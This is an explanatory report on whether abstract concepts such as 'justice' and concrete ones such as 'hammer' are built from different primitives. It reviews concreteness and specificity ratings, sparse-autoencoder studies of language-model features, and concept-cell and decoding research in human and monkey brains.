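# Whether abstract concepts are built from different primitives than concrete ones, in neural networks and in brains

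## What makes a concept abstract, and what a primitive would be

Psychologists call a concept concrete when people can perceive what it refers to, and abstract when they can't. People can see and pick up a hammer but not justice, so "hammer" is concrete and "justice" is abstract. Whether the two kinds of concept have the same elementary parts is an old question about the human brain and a newer one about artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's language models. These networks also handle both words, and researchers can read and alter their internal states.

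There is some reason to suspect that abstract and concrete concepts are built from different parts. *The meaning of 'life' and other abstract words* (Hoffman, 2015) reviews decades of experiments in which people recognise, recall and understand concrete words more efficiently than abstract ones. Brain damage also tends to impair the processing of abstract words more, though a few patients show the reverse. But slower processing alone is weak evidence about parts, because abstract concepts might have different parts, fewer parts, or the same parts in a form that is harder to use.

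### Three senses of "abstract"

Part of the difficulty is that "abstraction" has several senses. *On abstraction* (Bolognesi, Burgers and Caselli, 2020) lists six from the work of one psychologist, Lawrence Barsalou. The question of primitives requires separating three properties.

A word's concreteness is the degree to which people can perceive the thing it stands for with their senses. In this report, "abstract concept" means only a concept that is low in concreteness, such as justice.

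Specificity is how narrow a category is. "Poodle" is more specific than "dog", and "dog" is more specific than "animal". Specificity differs from concreteness, although people often call general ideas "abstract". Bolognesi (2025), in *Beyond concreteness*, illustrates the difference with two pairs of examples from the linguists Barbara Dancygier and Eve Sweetser. "Black oak" is more specific than "tree" but no more concrete, and "ponder" is more specific than "think" but just as abstract.

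Surface invariance means responding to the same content across wordings, languages, pictures or sounds. If part of a network becomes active for the English word "hammer", the French word "marteau" and a photograph of a hammer, machine-learning researchers might well call that part abstract, even though the concept of a hammer is highly concrete. Unlike concreteness and specificity, which are properties of concepts, surface invariance is a property of a particular response inside a brain or a network.

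These properties don't always occur together. "Animal" is general but still concrete, because every animal is a physical thing. "Poodle" is specific and concrete. "Tuesday" is specific, since it refers to one day in seven, but a Tuesday has no look, sound or smell. A brain or a network could in principle have a surface-invariant response to any of the three.

The definition of concreteness itself is hard to apply to other words. Nobody can perceive a unicorn, because none exist, but most people can immediately picture one. An electron is physical but far too small to see. *What Are Abstract Concepts?* (Löhr, 2021) discusses the similar case of "atom", a word that applies to a physical object but whose meaning couldn't be taught just by pointing at atoms or models of them. Löhr thinks psychologists mostly want to know whether people could acquire a concept through perception and action alone,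 and a physical referent doesn't guarantee that.

"Pain" is awkward for the opposite reason. People feel pain as directly as anything else, but through none of the classic five senses. Reinboth and Farkaš (2022), in *Ultimate Grounding of Abstract Concepts*, treat it as accepted that "democracy" is more abstract than "pain". That ranking makes sense only if inner feeling counts as a kind of experience.

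Concreteness can depend on the person. Banks, Borghi and colleagues (2023) give the example of colour in *Consensus Paper*. People blind from birth know that red is closer to orange than to green, but they can have learned this only by indirect means such as language, because "red" has no referent they can perceive.

### How researchers measure concreteness and specificity

In practice, researchers measure how concrete a word is by asking people to rate it. The standard English ratings come from *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas* (Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman, 2014). More than four thousand people recruited online took part, and about 25 of them rated each word from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). The instructions described a concrete word as one whose meaning a person can convey by pointing or demonstrating, such as "couch" or "jump", and an abstract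 word as one that takes other words to explain, such as "justice". The dataset covers 37,058 words and 2,896 two-word expressions, and a word's concreteness is the average of its ratings.

Raters didn't quite follow Brysbaert and colleagues' instructions to consider all the senses and their own actions when judging concreteness. The average ratings rise mainly with how strongly people see or touch the referent (correlations of .45 and .41), and the correlation for hearing is negative, at −.26. "Deafening" scored 1.41, close to the bottom of the scale, although a deafening sound is very easy to perceive. "Atom" scored a middling 3.34, and "month" scored 4.20, well on the concrete side, although a month can't be seen. The ratings are useful for large sets of words, but a single word's score can mislead badly.

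A related measure is imageability, or how easily a word calls up a mental image. Hoffman reports that it correlates with concreteness at .83 in the older norms of Allan Paivio and colleagues. Most researchers treat the two as interchangeable, but each accounts for only about 69 per cent of the variation in the other, so some words can be exceptions, plausibly including "unicorn".

Hoffman treats concreteness as a continuum rather than a division between two kinds of word. "Property", for example, is less abstract than "circumstance" and less concrete than "beach". Reinboth and Farkaš offer a reason for this in their account of grounding, the link between a concept and perception, action, feeling or social experience. They describe two routes to grounding, one directly through the body and the other through language and other people. A concept can depend on both routes in any proportion, so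 there is no natural boundary between concrete and abstract concepts.

The distribution of concreteness ratings has two peaks, one abstract and one concrete. An average near the middle of the scale usually reflects disagreement among raters. If half of them give a word 1 and half give it 5, the average is 3, but no rater thought the word was halfway concrete. In *Statistical and methodological problems with concreteness and other semantic variables*, Pollock (2017) examined 14,592 nouns and found only a handful with an average near 3 on which raters more or less agreed. Ambiguity is a likely cause, because raters see each word without a sentence around it, and a "chair" can be a seat or the head of a committee. Pollock also checked the materials of twelve published experiments, and in every one the supposedly abstract words were, on average, words that raters disagreed about.

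So a score in the middle of the scale often reflects a mixture of meanings or opinions. That weakens the ratings as evidence for a continuum, but concepts still don't divide cleanly into two categories, since "pain" and "electron" are in-between cases even when everyone has the same meaning in mind. Banks and colleagues go further and would replace the continuum with a space of many dimensions, including emotion, social interaction and the separate senses. Experimenters should therefore choose words that raters agree about.

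Measuring specificity takes a different approach, because a category is narrow only in comparison with others. Bolognesi and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy from "entity" downwards, and in one version of their measure simply counted how many levels down a noun sits. Over 13,518 nouns, specificity correlated with concreteness at only .26 to .35, depending on the version. Ravelli, Bolognesi and Caselli (2024), in *Specificity ratings for English data*, instead showed people four words at a time and asked for the most and the least specific. For their roughly one thousand words the correlation came out higher, at .55. The two properties tend to go together, then, but all four combinations exist:

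| | General | Specific |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | body | maggot |
| Abstract | knowledge | neurotic |

Few nouns are both abstract and specific. Bolognesi and colleagues found only ten, including "monotheism" and "summons", in the abstract half of one scale and the specific half of the other, partly because their measure places most nouns in the general half. Textbook examples of abstract concepts, such as "idea" and "belief", are also very general.

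An experiment that compares "belief" with "dog" varies both concreteness and specificity, so either could explain a difference in the results. Lamarra, Villani and Bolognesi (2025), in *Specificity effect in concrete/abstract semantic categorization task*, varied the two separately and asked people to sort Italian words into concrete and abstract. People were faster with concrete words than with abstract ones, and faster with specific words than with general ones, and the two effects did not significantly interact. Bolognesi also reports that in English and Italian text, it is mainly general words that appear in a wider range of contexts, whether they are concrete or abstract. Researchers had long attributed this wider range to abstract words. Any claim about the parts of abstract concepts also needs to be tested with abstractness and specificity separated.

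### What a primitive would be, and four rival claims

A primitive is an element that a system uses to build its representations of many concepts, and that is not itself built from other such elements. The 26 letters are the primitives of English spelling, because they make up every word and no letter is made of other letters. There is no agreed set of primitives for concepts. Psychologists describe a concept's meaning in terms of features, which are properties such as "has a handle" for "hammer". Some features could be primitives, but others, like "has a handle", seem to have parts of their own.

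"Different primitives" could mean several things, and at least four claims compete:

- Concrete concepts have a separate code. Paivio's dual-coding theory, for example, gives them a store of sensory representations in addition to a verbal one. Evidence for this would be a part of the brain or network that holds a distinct kind of representation for concrete concepts, so that damage there harms them and largely spares abstract ones.
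- Both kinds of concept draw on the same features, in different number or with different overlap. In support, a single set of features would describe "hammer" and "justice" equally well, with one of them having fewer features or sharing more of them with other concepts.
- The ingredients differ, with sight, touch and movement for "hammer", and perhaps emotion, social experience and language for "justice". The telling result would be that removing one sort of ingredient damages one kind of concept and leaves the other intact.
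- The parts are alike and the organisation differs. "Hammer" might sit close to similar things, such as "mallet", and "justice" close to things that merely occur with it, such as "court". To support this, the pattern of relations would have to differ between the two kinds of concept while their features did not.

Only some of these claims imply different primitives. If the second or fourth claim fully explains the difference between abstract and concrete concepts, their primitives are the same. If abstract concepts use a separate code, their primitives are clearly different. The claim about ingredients is compatible with either answer. If "justice" has ingredients that no concrete concept uses, the primitives differ, but if "hammer" also contains a little emotion and "justice" a little vision, both use the same primitives in different proportions. Much of the evidence that people cite for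 different primitives fits a difference in proportions just as well.

The claims can also be true together. Hoffman argues that abstract and concrete words differ both in their components and in how they relate to one another, and that concrete words have richer representations. Hoffman adds that the meanings of abstract words shift more with context, so people need more mental control to settle on the right one. Damage to that control would make abstract words harder to understand even if they shared all their primitives with concrete words.

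### Reading the parts of a network and a brain

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list, called its activations, from the ones before it. A list of a thousand numbers fixes a point in a thousand-dimensional space, just as two numbers fix a point on a map, so every word in its context has a position in this activation space.

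A direction is a line in that space along which one property varies. In a toy network with only two numbers per word, "hammer" might be (2, 1) and "justice" (−1, 0.5), and concreteness might vary along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives a word's concreteness, which is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 for "hammer" and −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 for "justice". Both of a word's numbers contribute to its concreteness, so neither represents it alone.

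Researchers can also change an activation to test whether the network uses a direction. In ablation, they remove the part that lies along the direction. For "hammer", this leaves (0.8, −0.6), which scores zero for concreteness. In steering, they add more of the direction instead. If the network's output then changes in the expected way, the network was using the direction. Finding candidate directions by hand is slow, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

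Brain studies are much more limited. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which rises where nerve cells have been active. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes, typically two or three millimetres across, each containing a great many cells. A word therefore produces a pattern of signal strengths over thousands of cubes, blurred in space and delayed by several seconds. The pattern shows where activity correlates with a word's meaning, but researchers need studies of brain damage and brain stimulation to test whether the meaning depends on that activity.

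A cube of brain tissue has no counterpart in a network, so representational similarity analysis compares which items have similar patterns within each system. Suppose the brain patterns for "hammer" and "saw" correlate at .8, those for "saw" and "justice" at .2, and those for "hammer" and "justice" at .1. In the network, the same pairs might score .9, .4 and .3. Both systems rank the three pairs in the same order, so by rank they match perfectly. Three pairs are weak evidence, but a hundred words give 4,950 pairs.

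Two systems can represent exactly the same similarities between concepts and still build those concepts from different primitives. For example, rotating a network's whole activation space preserves every distance between words but changes what each individual number represents.

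## Whether a network's features are true building blocks

A rotation changes all the individual numbers in an activation, so they are poor candidates for a network's primitives. Many single artificial neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so they are not the better candidates researchers once hoped for. Most researchers now look for features that correspond to directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for a true set of units. The set should be complete and unique, with no other set doing equally well, and each unit should be atomic, with no smaller units inside it. If networks have no such set, it is unclear what it would mean for "hammer" and "justice" to share primitives.

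### More features than dimensions

The linear representation hypothesis holds that an activation is a weighted sum of directions, one for each feature:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Here x is a text, f(x) is the network's activation for it, a₁ is the direction of the first feature, and z₁(x) is how strongly that feature is present. The short form is f(x) = Az(x), where the columns of A are the M directions and z(x) lists the strengths of all M features. The hypothesis usually includes the assumption that z(x) is sparse, meaning that almost all the features are absent from any given text. For example, a headline about a tennis final involves tennis, two players and perhaps England, but not tax law.

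Sparsity, meaning that few features are present at once, allows a network to have more features than dimensions. Suppose a network represents each word with two numbers but has three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart in a plane. To read a feature, we multiply the activation by the feature's direction, number by number, and add the results. We treat any feature with a reading below zero as absent. If one feature is present at strength 1, it reads 1 and the other two read −0.5, which correctly identifies it. If two are present at that strength, each reads 0.5 and the third reads −1, so we still identify the right pair, but at half strength. If all three are present at that strength, their directions cancel out and every reading is 0.

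In a space with thousands of dimensions, far more directions can be nearly perpendicular, and they interfere much less. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that if at most k of m features are present at once, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough to read every feature by multiplying and adding. Because m appears only inside a logarithm, the possible number of features grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A more elaborate readout would need only about k log(m/k) dimensions, so the number of features that fit depends on whether the next layer has to read them in one simple step.

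Garg and colleagues also showed that two features can have strongly overlapping directions and still be read perfectly, as long as the direction used to read each one is perpendicular to the direction used to store the other. Overlapping directions for "hammer" and "saw" would therefore not prove that the two share a part. These results concern what a network could store, and a different method is needed to find out what it does store.

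### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder estimates A and z from the activations alone. In a toy network, "hammer" has the activation (3, 4) and "justice" has (−4, 3). An autoencoder for this network has a dictionary of three features, with directions (0.6, 0.8), (−0.8, 0.6) and (0, −1).

1. The encoder computes a score for each feature by multiplying the activation by a set of learned weights and adding a learned offset. Here the weights equal the directions and the offsets are zero, so "hammer" scores 5, 0 and −4.
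2. The autoencoder then makes the scores sparse. The simplest version replaces negative scores with zero, which leaves 5, 0 and 0. A common alternative, called Top-K, also discards everything except the k largest scores.
3. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by its feature's direction and adds the results. Five times (0.6, 0.8) is (3, 4), so the reconstruction is perfect.
4. The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total of the scores. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit, the loss for "hammer" is 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over a very large number of activations.

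"Justice" scores 0, 5 and −3, so it uses only the second feature, and its loss is also 0.5. In this dictionary, "hammer" and "justice" share no features.

A second dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). It reconstructs "hammer" perfectly from its first two features and "justice" perfectly from its last two, at strengths 3 and 4 in each case. The two words now share the feature (0, 1), although nothing in the network has changed. The penalty is 0.7 for each word, so training on these two words alone would favour the first dictionary, where they share no features.

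More data can change which dictionary has the lower loss. Suppose "mallet" has the activation (4, 3). The first dictionary reconstructs it as (2.88, 3.84), with a loss of 2.44, while the second reconstructs it perfectly, with a loss of 0.7. The features an autoencoder finds depend on the text, the penalty and the size of the dictionary as well as on the network.

### Splitting, absorption and hierarchies

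A single feature in a small dictionary can become several in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. Leask and colleagues recount an example in which a small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer files as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary for the same network had three features in its place, including one for letters and one for digits.

Larger dictionaries also contain features with no counterpart in smaller ones. Leask and colleagues moved features one at a time from a larger dictionary for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, into a smaller one. Some features made the reconstruction worse because they repeated information the smaller dictionary already had, while others improved it by adding information it lacked. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half the size.

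A dictionary can also have a general feature that fails to respond when it should. Suppose there is one feature for words that begin with L and another for the word "lion". The "lion" direction can also encode the first letter, and then the L feature stays at zero for "lion". This is called absorption, and it lowers the penalty because one feature is active instead of two. *A is for Absorption* (2024) tested published dictionaries on first letters, and none of them matched a simple classifier trained directly on the activations. So the network had the information, but the dictionaries didn't represent it as one feature. Changing the autoencoder's settings helped only partly.

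Absorption mostly affects general features, which is a problem here because many abstract concepts are general. It also makes it hard to recover a hierarchy such as the one from "animal" down to "poodle". Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compared six kinds of autoencoder on activations from image models. Almost all the hierarchies they found had just two levels. Even when a general feature and a specific one were both active, the general feature tended to respond more weakly when the specific one responded more strongly, which they call soft absorption.

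Only one design regularly produced deeper hierarchies, and it made some odd groupings, such as placing angels among the birds. It also grouped swimming pools with billiard tables, presumably because the image model had learned from captions that use the word "pool" for both. Another design had a built-in hierarchy, but its lower-level features were often no more specific than the ones above them.

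A general feature is usually counted as the parent of a specific one if it is active whenever the specific one is. This test can pair unrelated concepts. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) found that it made a feature for time words such as "today" and "morning" the parent of a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat". They added a second requirement, that the parent's direction must help to reconstruct the child's concept, and an autoencoder built around both requirements found many more pairs that made sense.

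Autoencoders may be unable to capture some concepts, however large the dictionary. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of points in activation space. They prove that if the points of one concept surround those of another, no finite set of simple autoencoder features that are all active on the outer concept can exclude the inner one. "Every dog except poodles" could be such a concept, but few people would expect it to be a primitive, so this limit seems less damaging than absorption.

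### Different runs, different features

An autoencoder starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed. If its features were the network's own parts, the choice of seed should hardly matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their seeds and matched their features as closely as possible. They counted a feature as shared if the two versions had a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions. Only 30 per cent of features were shared between dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, a mid-sized language model. The figure was 42 per cent for a much smaller model and a dictionary of about 33,000.

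Across nine dictionaries trained on the smaller model with different random seeds, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to understand, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases.

Other studies have found more agreement, though the fraction depends heavily on the set-up. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other autoencoders. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64 per cent of features were stable when each input could activate 64 features, 56 per cent when it could activate 128, and almost none when it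 could activate 256. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders with more features shared a smaller fraction of them, and that longer training increased the overlap.

Features that recur tend to be the important ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed these stable features from the reconstruction and, separately, removed four times as many unstable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features harmed GPT-2's predictions far more. The unstable features often responded to word fragments or punctuation.

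The unstable features changed individually from seed to seed, but together they covered much the same region of activation space each time, so they were not just noise. That region is a property of the network, but the axes used to describe it depend on the autoencoder. A researcher who compared "hammer" and "justice" axis by axis would therefore partly be measuring the autoencoder's choice of axes.

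### Features with parts, and features with more than one dimension

Even a stable feature is not a primitive if it has parts. Leask and colleagues tested whether features have parts by training a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions learned by a first. For GPT-2, the first had 49,152 features and the second had 2,304, of which about four were active for each original feature. The second autoencoder split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with E.

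The sparsity penalty can lead an autoencoder to combine basic parts into single features. A dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six features, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. This lowers the penalty, but the features are further from the basic parts.

The smaller features explained only 55 per cent of the variation in the original directions. Given descriptions of the parts, another language model picked the original feature from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. Many dictionary features are therefore at least partly compounds. The smaller features aren't necessarily primitive either, since they also come from an autoencoder and may have parts of their own.

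Another objection is that some primitives may not be single directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) define a feature as irreducible if no rotation or shift turns it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. A feature that combines latitude and longitude is reducible because the two numbers are largely independent. A feature that covers several dog breeds is also reducible because a dog is normally only one breed.

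The days of the week are among the better candidates for an irreducible feature. In several language models, the activations for the days lie in order around a circle, which takes two dimensions. Engels and colleagues gave two of the models problems such as naming the day two days after Monday, then moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer, so the models were using the circle. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 of the 49 problems right, so having the circle doesn't show that a model can compute with it.

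Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether points between the days on the circle represent times between them, so that a point halfway from Wednesday to Thursday might mean late on Wednesday. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a separate early-to-late direction changed it by between one and two hours. When a sentence left it unclear which of two days was meant, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle rather than along it from one day to the other.

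So the circle behaves like seven separate states in a meaningful arrangement. Researchers have not settled whether "Tuesday" is one value of a two-dimensional primitive or a compound of ordinary directions. Engels and colleagues found few other clear cases and could not tell whether such features are rare or just hard to find.

### The case for atomic features

In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, who had earlier worked out how many features a network can store, replied to much of this criticism in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that f(x) = Az(x) holds exactly, with M features in total and at most K present in any text. They also assume that different sparse combinations of features give clearly different activations, and that texts cover every combination of K features at many different strengths.

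They then prove that the dictionary is unique in a strong sense. Any dictionary that reproduces every activation needs at least K features for some text. If it has the same total number of features as the original, it needs more than K for some text, unless it is the original in a different order. If it has fewer features in total, it needs at least 2K for some text.

Peng and colleagues explain the idea with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word is efficient until the person has to describe a tree without a sidewalk, which takes "sidewalktree" plus a word for the absence of a sidewalk. If people need to describe enough different scenes, separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better. "Mallet" had a similar effect in the toy example above.

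The theorem can't show that real networks meet its assumptions, so the theory needs a prediction that could fail. This comes from a second theorem, the recovery principle, which covers dictionaries that are too small to hold every atomic feature. If such a dictionary has the right sparsity and is close to the best possible for its size, it should contain the commonest atomic features of its training text. A feature is guaranteed to appear if

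pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where pᵢ is the proportion of texts that contain the feature, m is the size of the dictionary, C is a constant, and T(m) is the sum of the proportions for all features less common than the m-th. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and rarer features pass the threshold.

Three predictions follow, and Peng and colleagues tested them with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features for two large models:

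- Many features of a small dictionary should also be in every larger one. Of the features in dictionaries of 4,096, 73 per cent for one model and 69 per cent for the other had a match in all five larger sizes.
- Dictionaries trained on different text should share the features that are common in both. Between 26 and 59 per cent matched across pairs of data sources. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, reached at most 15 per cent.
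- Large enough dictionaries should contain both general and specific features. For spelling, places and biological species, recovery at every level was best in the two largest sizes.

The third result may explain splitting. Suppose the atomic features are "pet", "dog" and "cat". A dictionary with room for one feature learns a blend that responds to all pets. With room for two, the best choice is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so the general feature disappears. With room for three, the general feature returns. Similarly, a feature for words that begin with A got worse as the dictionary grew and then recovered. This decline disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features per text as the largest, which suggests that too tight a limit on active features causes much of the splitting. If this explanation is right, the Einstein feature could also be a blend that a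 better-chosen dictionary would separate, though nobody seems to have checked this for GPT-2.

This is the best evidence so far that networks have something like primitives, but it has gaps. Both models were embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers for tasks such as search. Peng and colleagues suggest studying the inner layers of other language models next, which is where Paulo and Belrose found that most features changed with the seed. A feature could also persist across dictionaries because it is a common pattern in text, even if the network doesn't use it. Ruling that out would require ablation or steering. About 30 per cent of the features in the 4,096 dictionaries did not persist, so researchers can't treat every dictionary entry as a primitive.

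### Rare features can look like missing ones

The recovery principle also makes it risky to conclude that a network lacks a feature. Suppose a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, so that the tenth most common feature is a hundred times rarer than the first. The number of features a dictionary is guaranteed to recover under the theorem then grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. A dictionary of 131,072 is 32 times as large as one of 4,096, but it is guaranteed to recover fewer than six times as many features. In simulations, dictionaries recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees, but the most common features still have the best chance of being recovered.

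Experiments on language models show the same tendency. Paulo and Belrose found that the least frequently active features are the ones that fail to recur with another seed, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes rare and context-specific features as the unstable ones in general. Leask and colleagues cite a case from the AI company Anthropic in which only the larger of two dictionaries had features for certain individual chemical elements. The elements are physical substances, so abstractness can't explain why the smaller dictionary lacked those features.

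Any comparison of how many features a network has for abstract and concrete words has to account for word frequency. If a dictionary has a feature for "hammer" but none for "jurisprudence", the network may represent "jurisprudence" by combining other features, or it may have a dedicated feature that was too rare in the training text for the dictionary to pick up. An equally rare concrete word, such as "trowel", would be a fairer comparison than "hammer".

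## Responses that ignore surface form, in brains and in networks

A surface-invariant feature keeps responding when the language, format or medium changes. It is a better candidate for part of a concept than a feature that only recurs in every dictionary, because a recurring feature may respond only to surface details such as spelling or punctuation.

### Concept cells in the human brain

Researchers can rarely record single neurons in people, because it takes surgery. When drugs fail to control a patient's epilepsy, surgeons sometimes implant electrodes to find where the seizures begin, and fine wires at the tips can pick up the firing of individual neurons. Many of these recordings come from the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala.

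Some neurons in the human brain, known as concept cells, respond to one person, place or thing in almost any form. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, give the example of neurons that respond to different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to her written and spoken name. fMRI can't detect concept cells because neighbouring cells usually respond to unrelated things.

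In *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021) recorded 2,512 neurons from twelve patients. They first screened pictures to find four that made some of each patient's neurons respond. The patient then read a question such as "Bigger?", saw two of the four pictures in turn, and chose one. A neuron counted as a concept neuron if it responded to exactly one of the four pictures and also fired more for questions that named what that picture showed. Of the 128 neurons that responded to exactly one picture, 61 also met this second condition.

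One of the 61 preferred a picture of a tie. If a picture of a strawberry followed the tie, the neuron fired again during the strawberry, about 400 milliseconds later than it would have for the tie itself. Thirty-three of the concept neurons behaved like this. They didn't when patients only had to count red crosses on the screen or compare the strawberry with something other than the tie, and there was no clear effect when patients judged which picture was brighter. So the late response seems to depend on thinking about what a tie is, even with no tie in view. The relations in the paper's title, such as "bigger", are abstract, but each cell was tuned to one of the things being compared, and a picture could show all of those things.

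The invariance extends to grammar. *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* (2024) found that cells selective for a particular noun became active again when patients read a pronoun that referred to it.

A 2025 study complicates the picture of one cell for one concept by proposing that some concept cells respond to faces that look alike rather than to a known person. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the study showed each picture only once and used a weak criterion for a response. They add that the cells fired after about 438 milliseconds, which is late for visual perception. Quian Quiroga helped discover concept cells and so has a stake in the dispute, but the timing objection is strong.

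In *Semantic Tuning of Single Neurons in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, researchers analysed each cell's firing during the recording and chose new items by how close in meaning they were to earlier items that had made the cell respond. The cells' responses were graded by similarity of meaning, not all-or-none. A concept cell may therefore respond to a small range of related meanings.

### Building blocks of memories

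Arruda and Quian Quiroga call concept cells building blocks of episodic memory, the memory of particular events, not primitives that make up concepts. In their account, if you meet a friend in a café, the groups of cells for the friend and the café come to overlap, which links the two in memory. The cells hold no detail about either one but act as pointers to other parts of the cortex, where the details are stored.

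Concept cells link things by experience rather than by category. One neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, who starred with her in *Friends*, but not to the rest of the cast. Another responded to an aeroplane and to Leslie Nielsen, an actor in the film *Airplane!* Such links can form within hours, after researchers repeatedly show a patient two unrelated things together. Concept cells seem to respond similarly in any context. *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2026) reports that memory for an item in its context depends on the coordinated activity of separate groups of neurons.

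Evidence from brain damage also suggests that concepts aren't made of concept cells. Epilepsy surgery removed much of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of the patient H.M.'s brain, and he could no longer form new memories of events. Yet he did about as well as other people on tests of general knowledge and meaning, apart from subtle problems that researchers later attributed to damage outside the region. If concepts were made of these cells, H.M. should have had far more trouble with meaning.

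### Abstraction as generalisation

Cells with a single preferred concept are unusual. Most neurons in areas concerned with thought respond to a mixture of properties, but a group of neurons can represent something invariantly even if no single member does. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) therefore calls a group's representation of a property abstract if a linear decoder trained to detect the property in some conditions also works in conditions that were not part of its training. A linear decoder multiplies each neuron's firing rate by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold.

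Courellis, Minxha and colleagues, who applied the definition to people, illustrate it with a pedestrian who must look right first in some countries and left first in others. Suppose two neurons fire at different rates at four road crossings, and a decoder has to tell Britain from France. We train it only on the two city crossings. The best dividing line is midway between them, so the decoder adds twice the first neuron's rate to the second's and answers France if the total is above 15. The table shows two possible sets of firing rates for the four crossings.

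| Crossing | Rates in arrangement A | Score | Rates in arrangement B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British city | 2, 6 | 10 | 2, 6 | 10 |
| French city | 6, 8 | 20 | 6, 8 | 20 |
| British countryside | 4, 2 | 10 | 8, 4 | 20 |
| French countryside | 8, 4 | 20 | 2, 9 | 13 |

In arrangement A, the decoder gets both countryside crossings right, although it was not trained on either. In arrangement B, it gets both wrong. But B contains as much information about the country, because the second neuron always fires below 7 in Britain and above 7 in France. A decoder trained on all four crossings would make no mistakes. So both arrangements represent the country, but only A represents it in an abstract format.

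City versus countryside is also an abstract property in arrangement A. The first neuron's rate minus twice the second's is −10 in both cities and 0 in both stretches of countryside, so a decoder trained to tell city from countryside in one country would also work in the other. Both neurons respond to both properties, so neither is a "France cell". Bernardi and colleagues define cross-condition generalisation performance as a decoder's average success over all such divisions into training and test conditions. It would be about 50 per cent for randomly placed points.

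They measured it in 1,378 neurons from two monkeys. The monkeys had learned how to respond to each of four images, and every 50 to 70 trials the rules for all four changed without warning. After a change, the monkeys beat chance even on images they had not yet seen under the new rules, so they must have inferred which set of rules was in force. Just before each image appeared, the hippocampus and two areas of the frontal cortex represented this hidden context in an abstract format. Once the image appeared, an ordinary decoder could still read the context from one of the frontal areas with about 90 per cent accuracy, but cross-condition generalisation there fell to chance.

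Bernardi and colleagues found the same format in a small artificial network. They trained it to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. A decoder could read all 35 ways of splitting the eight digits into two groups of four from the network's last hidden layer, but only the two splits the network had learned to report generalised across conditions. So training a network to use a distinction can be enough to make the network represent that distinction in an abstract format.

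In *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024) gave a similar task to epilepsy patients. Courellis (2025), a doctoral dissertation that includes the study, describes 17 patients who learned which of two buttons to press for each of four images. Every 15 to 32 trials, the correct button switched for all four images. A patient who understood this could make one mistake after a switch and then get the other three images right straight away. Patients did this in some sessions but not in others.

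The researchers pooled 494 hippocampal neurons across patients and compared sessions in which patients made the inference with sessions in which they didn't. The context was in an abstract format only in sessions with inference, and within those sessions the abstract format was absent on trials where patients made an error. Some patients made the inference only after the researchers spent a few minutes explaining the structure of the task, and their hippocampal activity then had a similar geometry. The result held when the researchers removed every neuron that was individually tuned to the context, so it didn't depend on a few "context cells". The researchers didn't alter the activity, so the study can't show that the inference depended on this format.

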